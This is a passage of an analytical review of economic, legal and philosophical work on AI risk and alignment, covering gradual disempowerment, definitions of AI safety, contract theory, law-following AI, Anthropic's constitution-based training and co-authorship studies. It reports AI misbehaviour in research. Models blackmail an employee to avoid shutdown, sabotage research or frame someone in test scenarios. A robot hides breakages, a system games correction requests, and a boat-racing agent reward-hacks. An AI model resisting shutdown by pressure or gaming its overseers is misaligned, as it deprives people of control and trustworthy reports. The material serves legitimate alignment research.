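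Jedlička's criticism is more damaging to Kasirzadeh, in whose account rioters only deepen the crisis, than to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that resistance will weaken as people become less necessary. Jedlička's own history partly supports them, since he admits that the machine-breakers' impact was often short-lived. His examples are better evidence that timing matters. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people who resist while their work is still needed have more power than people who wait.

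He also concedes that society might follow the gradual scenarios for years before an uprising, that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that AI systems might attempt a takeover whatever the public does.

### Is it enough to align each system?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning every AI system with its designers' intentions is "not sufficient", because each system can do what its owner asks while society drifts away from what people want. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would keep a society of people, institutions and AI systems responsive to human values. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for this.

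Alignment could even make the problem worse. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people. A government is more likely to replace them with machines if researchers have made the machines reliably obedient.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group seize power, is not convinced that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) argues that the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. Even if wages disappear, some people will still own the companies, and AI can invest their money for them. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment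 is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that the answer depends on what "solved" means. He agrees that the danger would go away if AI carried out what humanity would want on reflection, but he thinks it remains if AI only does what its developer wants, because a government's AI would serve the institution and not the people who nominally run it. He noted that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has little say in how they are spent. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed, which is closer to a violent takeover.

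Kulveit's distinction matters because most technical alignment work aims at something closer to the developer's wishes than to humanity's. Moral philosophers have also worked on the separate question of whose values an AI should follow. Davidson's guess depends on leaders having AI that tells them unwelcome truths, which takes more than obedience. When he tried to build the best case for gradual disempowerment, he imagined about 20 competing AI companies whose customers prefer to be flattered. In this scenario, people get used to AI systems keeping most of what they produce for worthless ends of their own. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but the systems in it are misaligned, even though they don't seek power.

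A second danger can reduce the value of alignment research, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the research cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 5 percent. If there is no other danger, humanity's chance of survival rises by 5 percentage points. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the chance that humanity gradually gives up control and dies out at 50 percent. If humanity faces that risk after avoiding a takeover, its chance of surviving both rises only from 45 to 47.5 percent, so the research is worth half as much. If the gradual risk is only 1 percent, the research keeps almost all its value. By the same reasoning, work on the gradual risk is worth more if alignment succeeds, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

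The calculation assumes that alignment research does nothing about gradual disempowerment, which is probably too pessimistic. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls it "exactly the sort of thing which corrigibility would solve". A corrigible system would at least let people change course, but they would still have to want to, and doing so might put them at a competitive disadvantage. Truthful AI could warn them earlier, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. The wider argument therefore gives alignment researchers more to do, but it weakens the claim that technical research is enough.

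### What counts as AI safety?

If surveillance and unemployment can help cause an existential catastrophe, the people who study them can reasonably be called AI safety researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count them even if no catastrophe were possible. Their definition, the "Safety Conception", covers all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, and only that work.

They think many researchers would accept this if asked but often act as if it were false. Some treat AI safety as the study of catastrophes from future systems. Others treat it as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude both proposals to license the largest models and Nick Bostrom's philosophical arguments.

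Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide definition partly because it explains what existing safety research has in common. Most technical work in the field consists of experiments on current models, and the results often apply to both small and large harms. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Under the catastrophic definition, two researchers could run similar experiments, but only the one who presented the results as relevant to future systems would count as working on safety. Researchers who present their results this way tend to believe in the danger already, so the definition keeps others out.

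They also argue that AI safety will prevent more harm if the field includes every useful project and expert. They want companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and conferences to present research on both bias and catastrophe. The systematic review *AI Safety for Everyone* also argues for a broad field.

One objection is that almost anything could count as safety under this definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that much valuable work on AI isn't about reducing harm. Some researchers ask whether those who use AI to exercise power do so legitimately, whether people are owed an explanation of a decision, or how AI could make new forms of political representation possible. The definition therefore excludes some work, but it depends on what a project aims at, and a company can claim to be reducing harm with almost any improvement to a product.

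The two philosophers fear that defining AI safety as preventing catastrophe allows "safety-washing", because a company can talk about distant dangers while it resists regulation now. Under their own broader definition, a company could present its spam filter as safety research. Neither definition prevents safety-washing, because the only real protection is to check what the research achieved.

Research on gradual disempowerment is hard to classify under the Safety Conception. If people end up comfortable but without influence, some will call that a harm and others a question of legitimacy, and whether the research counts as AI safety depends on who is right.

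Another worry is that work on catastrophes would lose its priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduced harm the most, though they suspect it wouldn't. This part of their argument is weaker than it looks, because they compare a community that funds whatever reduces harm most with communities that do the same under an extra restriction. The setup guarantees that the unrestricted community does better. But widening the definition changes who belongs to the field without determining how well funders choose, and a funder who accepted the wide definition and counted expected deaths might still put extinction first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that research on existing systems is easier to assess. That is a good reason to do it, but it could also lead funders to favour whatever harm they can measure.

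### A different cause, a less certain catastrophe

Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, changes the cause of catastrophe more than any other part of the argument. Neither account requires an AI system to have the wrong goal, though the process each describes could include one that does. Still, an economy that keeps growing after it has stopped serving people resembles Stuart Russell's dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner. Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for economies and governments as well as machines.

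Both papers keep the scale of the original argument, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini drop scale as a condition. But losing influence may not always be a catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI that is wiser than people.

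Both kinds of gradual catastrophe depend on the change being irreversible, but neither paper shows that it would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. People often delegate decisions and later take them back. Davidson adds that a slow process gives them time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, so he would leave most of the work until later. Kulveit and colleagues would rather start now, because they expect people to gradually lose the means to correct course.

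Technical alignment research remains one remedy among several, alongside monitoring, taxes on AI and stronger democratic institutions. Under the Safety Conception, alignment researchers would have to compete for funding by showing how much harm their work prevents, an amount Charles Jones had to guess.

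## Contract theory, law and moral philosophy in alignment research

Most economists, lawyers and ethicists who took up the catastrophic-risk argument wanted to change what people think about AI or what governments do about it, but a few have tried to change how researchers build it. They offered contract theory, law and moral philosophy to help with the technical problem of making a system do what people intend. An idea from another discipline can give alignment researchers a new method or experiment, or only new words for what they were already doing.

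### Why no contract covers every case

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, compare designing an AI system to hiring someone.

Nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what a worker earns for every possible action in every possible situation. If 30 things about a job could each turn out in two ways, the contract would have to cover more than a billion combinations. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Some terms, such as a promise to try hard, would also be useless because no court could check whether they had been met.

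In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, designers write a reward function that scores each action in each situation. Like people drafting a contract, they can't foresee everything. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should plan for them as economists plan for gaps in contracts. They match each reason for gaps in contracts to a reason for mistakes in reward functions, and a delivery robot can illustrate each.

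| Gap in a contract | Gap in a reward function | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | The designer did not foresee it | The robot trained in a room without vases |
| More terms would cost too much to write | More detail would cost too much to engineer | Listing every fragile object takes years |
| No court could verify the facts | No known technique can teach the goal | Nobody can define courtesy in a corridor |
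| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward | The owner will adjust it after a trial month |
| A court will settle disputes | Somebody else will fill the gap later | A supervisor decides unclear cases |
| One side hides information | The designer or the system hides information | The robot conceals breakages to keep its reward unchanged |

### The robot and the vase

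The vase example comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and other AI researchers. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and later a vase stands in its path. Suppose the robot earns one point per box. It can carry 60 boxes an hour if it goes straight through the vase and 50 if it goes around, so it breaks the vase. If the owner values the vase as much as 100 delivered boxes, the hour's work is worth −40 to the owner, compared with 50 if the robot had gone around.

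A person earning a dollar a box would go around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. Breaking it would earn her another $10, but she would expect to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Courts and customs supply them, and both sides know this when they sign.

The owner could deduct 100 points for a broken vase, but the robot would still run into the next object nobody had listed. Penalising every change to the room would not work, because moving boxes changes the room. How much the vase matters also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase does not matter, unless it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will hurt their recovery.

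Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore recommend building systems that can work out which actions the surrounding community would condemn and count that against taking them. Most research at the time tried to learn what individuals prefer, but a customer in a hurry may not care about the vase that the community's rules protect.

Contract theory also suggests that it can help to reward an easily measured goal less when another goal is hard to measure. Economists showed in the 1990s that paying teachers for test scores can be worse than paying a flat salary, because teachers neglect whatever the test doesn't measure. Suppose training can produce a fast self-driving car that scores 6 for speed and 2 for courtesy, or a slower, more courteous one that scores 3 and 4. If the two scores count equally, the fast car has the higher total, 8 to 7. If speed counts half as much, the courteous car does,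 5.5 to 5. Designers who know they measure courtesy poorly may therefore get a better car by reducing the reward for speed.

Another suggestion comes from the economics of job applications, where a degree can reveal ability if it is harder for less able people to get. A system loses more from human correction the further its goals are from what people want, so its willingness to ask for correction might show how well aligned it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a clever system could get around this by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with its overseers.

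### Where the comparison breaks down

Workers have their own goals before they sign a contract, whereas a designer chooses the machine's goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict of interest begins as soon as the designer chooses wrongly, because the system then pursues the goal it has instead of the one the designer meant.

Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Fines and a bad reputation don't deter a robot, so its designers would have to build in something like guilt, by making it count predicted disapproval as a loss. But a robot designed only to avoid disapproval could also hide a vase it had broken. Dishonest workers also hide damage, but they can be caught partly because they aren't much cleverer than their employers.

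The 2018 paper changed the vocabulary more than the methods. Researchers were already training systems on human feedback, the main practical answer to badly specified rewards, and the paper cites that work. But it explained to computer scientists why they should expect even careful engineers to misspecify rewards. This explanation supports the first part of the catastrophic-risk argument with decades of evidence about people, which anyone can check without trusting the AI safety community.

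### From rewards to institutions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether robots would need legal institutions of their own. Hadfield and Koh take up that question in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter in the National Bureau of Economic Research's volume on transformative AI. They assume that AI agents will have slightly wrong goals and ask what happens when such agents trade with one another.

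Small errors can have large effects. In one model, imperfect AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf among an unlimited number of other clones. If a good match depends on enough traits, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves. In another model, some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from the rest. Even if no machine seizes power, the faulty ones spread until the whole economy consists of AI producing AI and people consume nothing.

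Hadfield and Koh suggest registering AI agents, so that a court can identify who is responsible for them, and keeping records of their behaviour. They also suggest that agents might need a licence to work in law or finance, as people do, and assets of their own that a court could seize. Each suggestion raises new problems, since the law seldom holds owners liable for what they could not foresee, and agents may learn to falsify their records.

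Contract theory has also led to at least one experiment. Haupt and three colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, let AI systems write formal contracts with each other during training, and the systems cooperated better. But these contracts were enforceable, and Hadfield and Koh point out that real contracts are often incomplete or impossible to enforce.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, now funds more theory of this kind through a grant programme, the Alignment Project. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda for the programme, describes problems for economists to solve and lists the 2018 paper as suggested reading.

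A 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll concerns employers who don't know everything their workers could do. Suppose a worker keeps 20 percent of what a job earns and would make $10 from the one job the employer knows about. The worker will choose an unknown job only if it pays the worker at least $10. That job must then earn at least $50, so the employer keeps at least $40 without knowing what the job is.

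The guarantee fails if the worker can do severe damage without sharing the loss. For example, the worker will take an unknown job that has an even chance of earning $120 or ruining the employer, because it pays the worker $12 on average. The AI companies in Gabriel Weil's argument have the same incentive because they can't lose more than they own. UK AISI asks what arrangement would be best when an AI agent might be capable of sabotage.

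Economists were among the recipients of the first 60 grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* features a project by Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues, who study how rules and information affect behaviour. They will study "memory design", which relies on developers' ability to make an AI system forget things. Employers can't do this to workers, so the project may produce a method that contract theory didn't need when applied to people.

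### Machines that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars (2025) propose using existing law to limit what AI agents will do for their owners. They want agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, to refuse to act illegally no matter who gives the order. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", loyal agents that break the law for their owners whenever they expect to get away with it.

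The proposal responds to the danger that a government could replace its soldiers and police officers with machines that never refuse an order. Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and their co-authors also described this danger. The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain governments, because legal immunities often protect them and their officials. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require an AI agent to pass a test of whether it obeys the law before a government could use it in sensitive work.

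A law-following agent would have to find the relevant laws, interpret them, keep up with changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. It would then have to put its conclusion about the law ahead of its instructions. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this translation is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and judgments directly. They would also impose legal duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this idea their central innovation.

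The agent also needs a way to decide what the law requires when it is unclear. It could rely on its own reading, but an eccentric interpretation might cause chaos if many agents acted on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, as American federal judges do when they apply unsettled state law. The prediction would have to ignore the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, so this method is weakest in government, where O'Keefe and colleagues most want to use it. A single judge's ruling might also change the behaviour of every agent at once.

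### What law offers that preferences do not

An AI agent that does whatever its user wants will help with the user's crimes, while one that follows its developer's values may refuse lawful requests or impose the developer's politics. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples. They argue that law is a more legitimate limit on agents in a democracy, because elected representatives make it and courts can settle disputes about what it means. There is no comparable procedure for settling conflicts between people's preferences.

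A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier version that O'Keefe posted on a forum, objected that an AI following human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This might be true of an AI that weighed everyone's preferences, but one that follows its owner's will break a good law if the owner wants it to.

A better objection to using law to limit AI agents is that the law permits a great deal of cruelty, and a government that controls the agents may also be able to change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some immoral actions are legal and that the law sometimes requires immoral ones. They don't propose law as the only limit, and they think agents should sometimes be able to take legal risks.

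They also acknowledge that the proposal depends on alignment research. Nobody can yet guarantee that a system will follow its makers' intentions, so they can't guarantee that it will obey the law. The article sets researchers a goal but offers no new way to achieve it. AI companies were already instructing their agents to follow the law when the article appeared. In August 2025 more than forty scholars from law, computer science and other fields met to discuss the idea, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). So far the idea has produced a term, "law-alignment", and a list of research questions. A good test of whether agents obey the law would be more useful.

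### Which values should a system have?

The AI safety community's 2015 open letter said that AI systems must do "what we want them to do", without saying who "we" are. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that alignment researchers can't put off this question until they have solved the technical problem, because the technique they choose may favour some moral theories over others. Training a system to maximise a score, for example, suits theories that add up good consequences better than theories based on rights.

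Gabriel distinguished several possible meanings of alignment. Suppose a smoker asks an assistant to order cigarettes. The assistant could follow the instruction literally, or buy the usual brand in the usual amount, as the smoker intends. It could infer from past orders that the smoker prefers to smoke, or work out what the smoker would want with full information. It could also protect the smoker's health, or follow moral principles that take other people into account.

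People will always disagree about such principles, so Gabriel proposed looking for ones that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. They might start from human rights, vote, or choose rules without knowing how the rules would affect them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) also draws on contractualism, the family of moral theories that bases principles on agreement. Researchers still use distinctions Gabriel drew, and O'Keefe and colleagues cite him for some of theirs. But his argument did not include a procedure for training a model.

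### Teaching a model the reasons

In 2022 Anthropic was using written principles to train models to choose better answers. It later set out the values it wants its Claude models to have, with reasons, in a document it calls a constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the constitution also guides the writing of training material. Amanda Askell, one of the paper's co-authors, is a philosopher.

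Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop a failure that Anthropic had found in 2025. In one fictional scenario, an AI reads company emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Models sometimes blackmailed him. Other scenarios gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average. Kutasov and colleagues trained it further on various sets of examples, whose size they measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

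| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
| Same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| Same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| Same advice, without the final rewriting | About 3 million | 19% |

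The advice is the most interesting part because it differs so much from the test. In the training examples, the AI only gives advice to a person with a dilemma, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated work, while in the test the AI has the dilemma itself and can act. To make the examples, Claude wrote requests for advice based on sections of the constitution, drafted answers, and then rewrote each answer with the relevant section in view. Leaving out the rewriting removed nearly all the benefit.

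Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test hardly improved the model's behaviour in a separate, broader audit, where the model trained on advice did best. A company that relied on the original test alone could therefore have misjudged its model, and a government that licensed agents by testing whether they obey the law could make the same mistake.

The models' explanations suggest what the training changed. Before it, one model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but did so anyway because the stakes were high. It could predict what people would condemn, an ability Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had wanted AI to have in 2018, but it gave that condemnation too little weight. After the training, a model considered five options and accepted the shutdown, reasoning that the company's leaders had the right to decide.

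In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on its training text about AI, including science fiction in which AI turns on people. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

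### How far does the lesson carry?

The experiments used small and medium-sized models and a few kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the training works, and they don't expect it to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these techniques, scored zero on the original tests, but they say their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions in other situations.

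It is also unclear how much moral philosophy contributed to the improvement. Rewriting the answers brought them closer to the constitution and probably made them more thoughtful in general, so any careful text about good conduct might have worked as well. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a different moral code, or with statutes and court judgments. Using legal texts would also be the first serious test of O'Keefe's proposal.

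Models can generalize from harmful training too. Hadfield and Koh mention a model that other researchers had trained to write insecure code. It later advised someone with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

Good behaviour learned in one kind of situation does not always carry over to others. Anthropic trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from that training, it misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

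Despite these limits, the constitution has changed both an experiment and a method, which Gabriel's paper and the law-following proposal have not yet done. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. But the constitution doesn't meet Gabriel's demand for a fair way to choose the values, because a company chose them. O'Keefe and colleagues would object for the same reason.

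### Alignment research without extinction

All this work still treats technical alignment research as a remedy, but little of it depends on the threat of extinction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss biased hiring software and systems that resist being switched off as examples of the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues mention the risk to humanity's survival but write that their case "in no way depends" on it. Kutasov and colleagues think today's models are not yet capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, though they call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

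These researchers worry more about mistakes that can't be reversed. Parties to a contract can usually renegotiate, but a powerful AI system might resist a change to its goals, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield advise designers to choose the first reward function with later corrections in mind. O'Keefe and colleagues want rules to prevent the worst outcomes first, leaving courts and legislatures time to fix the rest.

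## Who cites and works with whom

Gillian Hadfield brought contract theory to alignment research by writing with a computer scientist, and the philosopher Amanda Askell helped write up Anthropic's experiments on teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour. Co-authorship and citation records can help show how common such partnerships are. The largest study of these records covers the AI safety and AI ethics communities, which both publish at computer science conferences. Fewer such records exist for economists and lawyers.

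### Two groups at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues, four for machine learning, five for language technology and three for the ethics or security of AI.

To find relevant papers, the researchers listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They found 11,831 papers containing at least one term. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

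The keywords alone would have been a poor filter. In a test on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had already sorted, the keywords caught 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but they also flagged 41 percent of the other papers as safety and 56 percent as ethics. The language model did much better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions, and each agreed with at least 90 percent of them.

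Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with only safety terms scored 1 and counted as pure safety, one with only ethics terms scored 0 and counted as pure ethics, and papers in between counted as mixed. Of the papers, 44.6 percent were pure safety, 45.9 percent pure ethics and 9.5 percent mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers, and built their network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

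Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1 percent. They interpret this to mean that in more than four in five collaborations, the collaborators both work exclusively on safety or both work exclusively on ethics. If authors had chosen collaborators regardless of group, homophily would have been about 51 percent.

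Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart authors were in the co-authorship network. Two authors are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps apart if they have only a co-author in common, and so on. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps. When they kept every link but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 percent.

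The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises homophily to 90.7 percent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. They recommend joint conference tracks and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to treat groups of people fairly and resist prompts meant to bypass its safeguards.

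### How deep is the divide?

They also found that 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed, which does not fit well with the picture of two closed camps. That percentage overstates how many people work on both subjects, because an author counts as mixed after using a single term from the other list. Still, fewer than half are specialists in the strict sense.

By Roytburg and Miller's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper would have made at least one of them mixed. Every link between the groups must therefore involve a mixed author, and the study seems to have assigned mixed authors to the side they lean towards. The percentages also suggest this. Homophily is 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, so for every 100 links between the groups there are about 277 within safety and 214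 within ethics. Those 491 links are 83.1 percent of the 591 total, which matches the headline figure and leaves no room for a third group. The headline figure therefore describes people who lean towards one subject, many of whom have published on both.

The method also creates some homophily. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its vocabulary counts towards both their labels, so they tend to get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this effect along with any real preference for one's own group, so the actual network could show more homophily than the shuffled one even without such a preference.

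A second network in the study avoids the problem. It links papers that share an author, and each paper is labeled from its own text. Homophily in this network is 71.2 percent, compared with about 52 percent by chance. So the divide is real, but probably smaller than the first figure suggests.

The evidence that a few brokers hold the communities together is weaker. The top 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the paths between the groups, but also on 52.9 percent when the labels are random. For the top 5 percent, the figures are 88.1 and 86.4 percent. Prolific authors connect almost any two groups in a network like this one. Removing 100 authors cuts the top 1 percent's share of the paths to zero, which Roytburg and Miller interpret as a sign of fragility, but the same thing happened in both of their randomised networks.

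Roytburg and Miller's abstract also attributes more than 85 percent of the connections to 5 percent of papers, but the table behind that claim counts authors. The version they published in July 2026 repeats the mistake.

The distances are the most surprising result:

| Steps | Pairs of safety authors connected | Pairs of ethics authors connected | Mixed-group pairs connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
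| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a given safety author than another ethics author. Some of the distance between the two communities comes from how scattered the ethics researchers are. By seven steps, the difference between mixed-group pairs and the average for pairs within a group is small enough to be due to chance.

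Many of the safety authors may never have thought much about extinction. The safety terms include "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "validation", and the instructions to Gemini used a method for making language models produce less harmful content as an example of safety research. Ahmed and colleagues describe the community that formed around existential risk as a coherent "epistemic community" with shared values and methods. That description hardly fits the safety group, in which 60 percent of pairs have no connection within seven steps. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where the AI safety community publishes much of its work. Their network therefore separates two research topics better than it separates people who fear extinction from people who don't.

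They suggest that the split comes from two disagreements, one over the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm and the other over engineers' complaint that ethicists' recommendations are too vague to build into software. Co-authorship data can't test either explanation, because someone who proves theorems about reward functions and someone who interviews welfare claimants might never write a paper together even if they admired each other's work.

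They might still read each other's work, and a citation network would be a better way to find out. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship partly because citations are hard to interpret. For example, the 2023 pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose four listed authors publicly objected to the letter. A citation count would have recorded that citation as a link between the two communities, despite the disagreement.

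### Two reviews of the same databases

Literature reviews examine the content of research rather than who collaborated on it. Two teams used Scopus and Web of Science, databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, to review research on the dangers of AI, and they formed very different impressions.

In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI". They found 233 results, then removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the researchers read each of the remaining 81.

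They found many bold claims with little support. A large share of the papers defined the danger in terms of machines becoming conscious, sentient or autonomous, usually without explaining how that would happen. Estimates of dates and probabilities were common. Kirk-Giannini and a co-author, for example, speculated that language models that act as agents could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 percent. Almost nobody discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. Most authors were computer scientists and engineers, some were analytical philosophers, and very few drew on the social sciences.

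Thorstad and Leggett were exceptions. Thorstad argued that physical limits on hardware and falling research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence unlikely. Leggett compared superintelligence to the market economy, which he described as a machine people have already built and given the single goal of earning a return on capital.

The claims about consciousness change the original argument and weaken it. Nick Bostrom's reasons why a system would resist being switched off hold whether or not it is aware of anything. In one of the 81 papers, however, AI develops motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Doubting that machines can be conscious is a good reason to dismiss that version, but not Bostrom's.

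Bareis and colleagues set out to find what this literature leaves out, and they conclude that its scenarios are "wishful worries" that policymakers should not put first. They want more attention to the power of large technology companies and to how society uses AI now. Their conclusions may be right, but they rarely report how many papers make a given claim, so a reader can't tell whether a "considerable proportion" means 20 papers or 50. They also searched a little too early to see how economists would use the argument, since Charles Jones's first paper on it did not appear in a journal until that December.

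*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a much more practical field. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who argued that many small harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe. In November 2023, she and Gyevnar searched the same databases for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected by citations to eleven influential works, including the 2015 priorities document by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates.

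They sorted these papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as corrupted images or wrongly labelled examples that cause a system to make mistakes. The second largest was about the difficulty of monitoring what a system does. Research on AI with goals that conflict with human preferences was mostly in the fourth largest group, on lack of control. The smallest group contained the papers that address existential risk directly, along with mathematical work on systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. Across the whole sample, the most common type of work was developing and testing an algorithm.

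Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of the safety engineering already used for aircraft and medicines. They worry that presenting it as the study of extinction drives away useful researchers and makes people who don't believe the predictions resist safety measures. But they want research on existential risk to continue.

Their search terms helped to produce this result. In statistics and machine learning, "robust" commonly describes a method that copes well with messy data, so a search for it will find a lot of work on noise. They excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, but they acknowledge that they also left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and similar forums, where a reader would expect to find more work on catastrophe.

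Both descriptions could be accurate, because the teams searched for different things. One looked for work on extinction and found speculation, while the other looked for work on robustness and found engineering. Papers that appear in both samples are the most likely to connect the fear of catastrophe to technical work, so it would be useful to count them. If there are very few, the peer-reviewed case for alignment research is split, with the reasons for worry in one set of papers and the proposed solutions in another.

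### Who cites Jones?

Economists' citations are easier to trace because RePEc, a large database of economics research, lists the works that cite each paper. In May 2026 it had 25 entries citing *The AI Dilemma*, Jones's 2024 paper on how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. Merging different versions of the same study leaves 17 works. Judging by their titles, they cover the following subjects.

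| Subject | Works |
|---|---|
| Extinction, superintelligence or control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 4 |
| Growth and the data economy | 4 |
| Prices, news and online knowledge | 3 |
| Jobs and public finance | 2 |
| Generative AI in general | 1 |
| Unclear from the title | 3 |

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote two of the four works in the first row. Henry Thompson wrote one on the economics of superintelligence, and Joshua Gans asked whether "socially minded governance" can control AGI. No title mentions alignment. Three authors, Growiec, Gans and Yongheng Hu, account for eight of the 17 works, so fewer economists have responded to Jones than the total suggests. RePEc's page for Jones's earlier working paper lists no other citing works. RePEc lists only three works that cite Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, and one of them is about AI safety policy.

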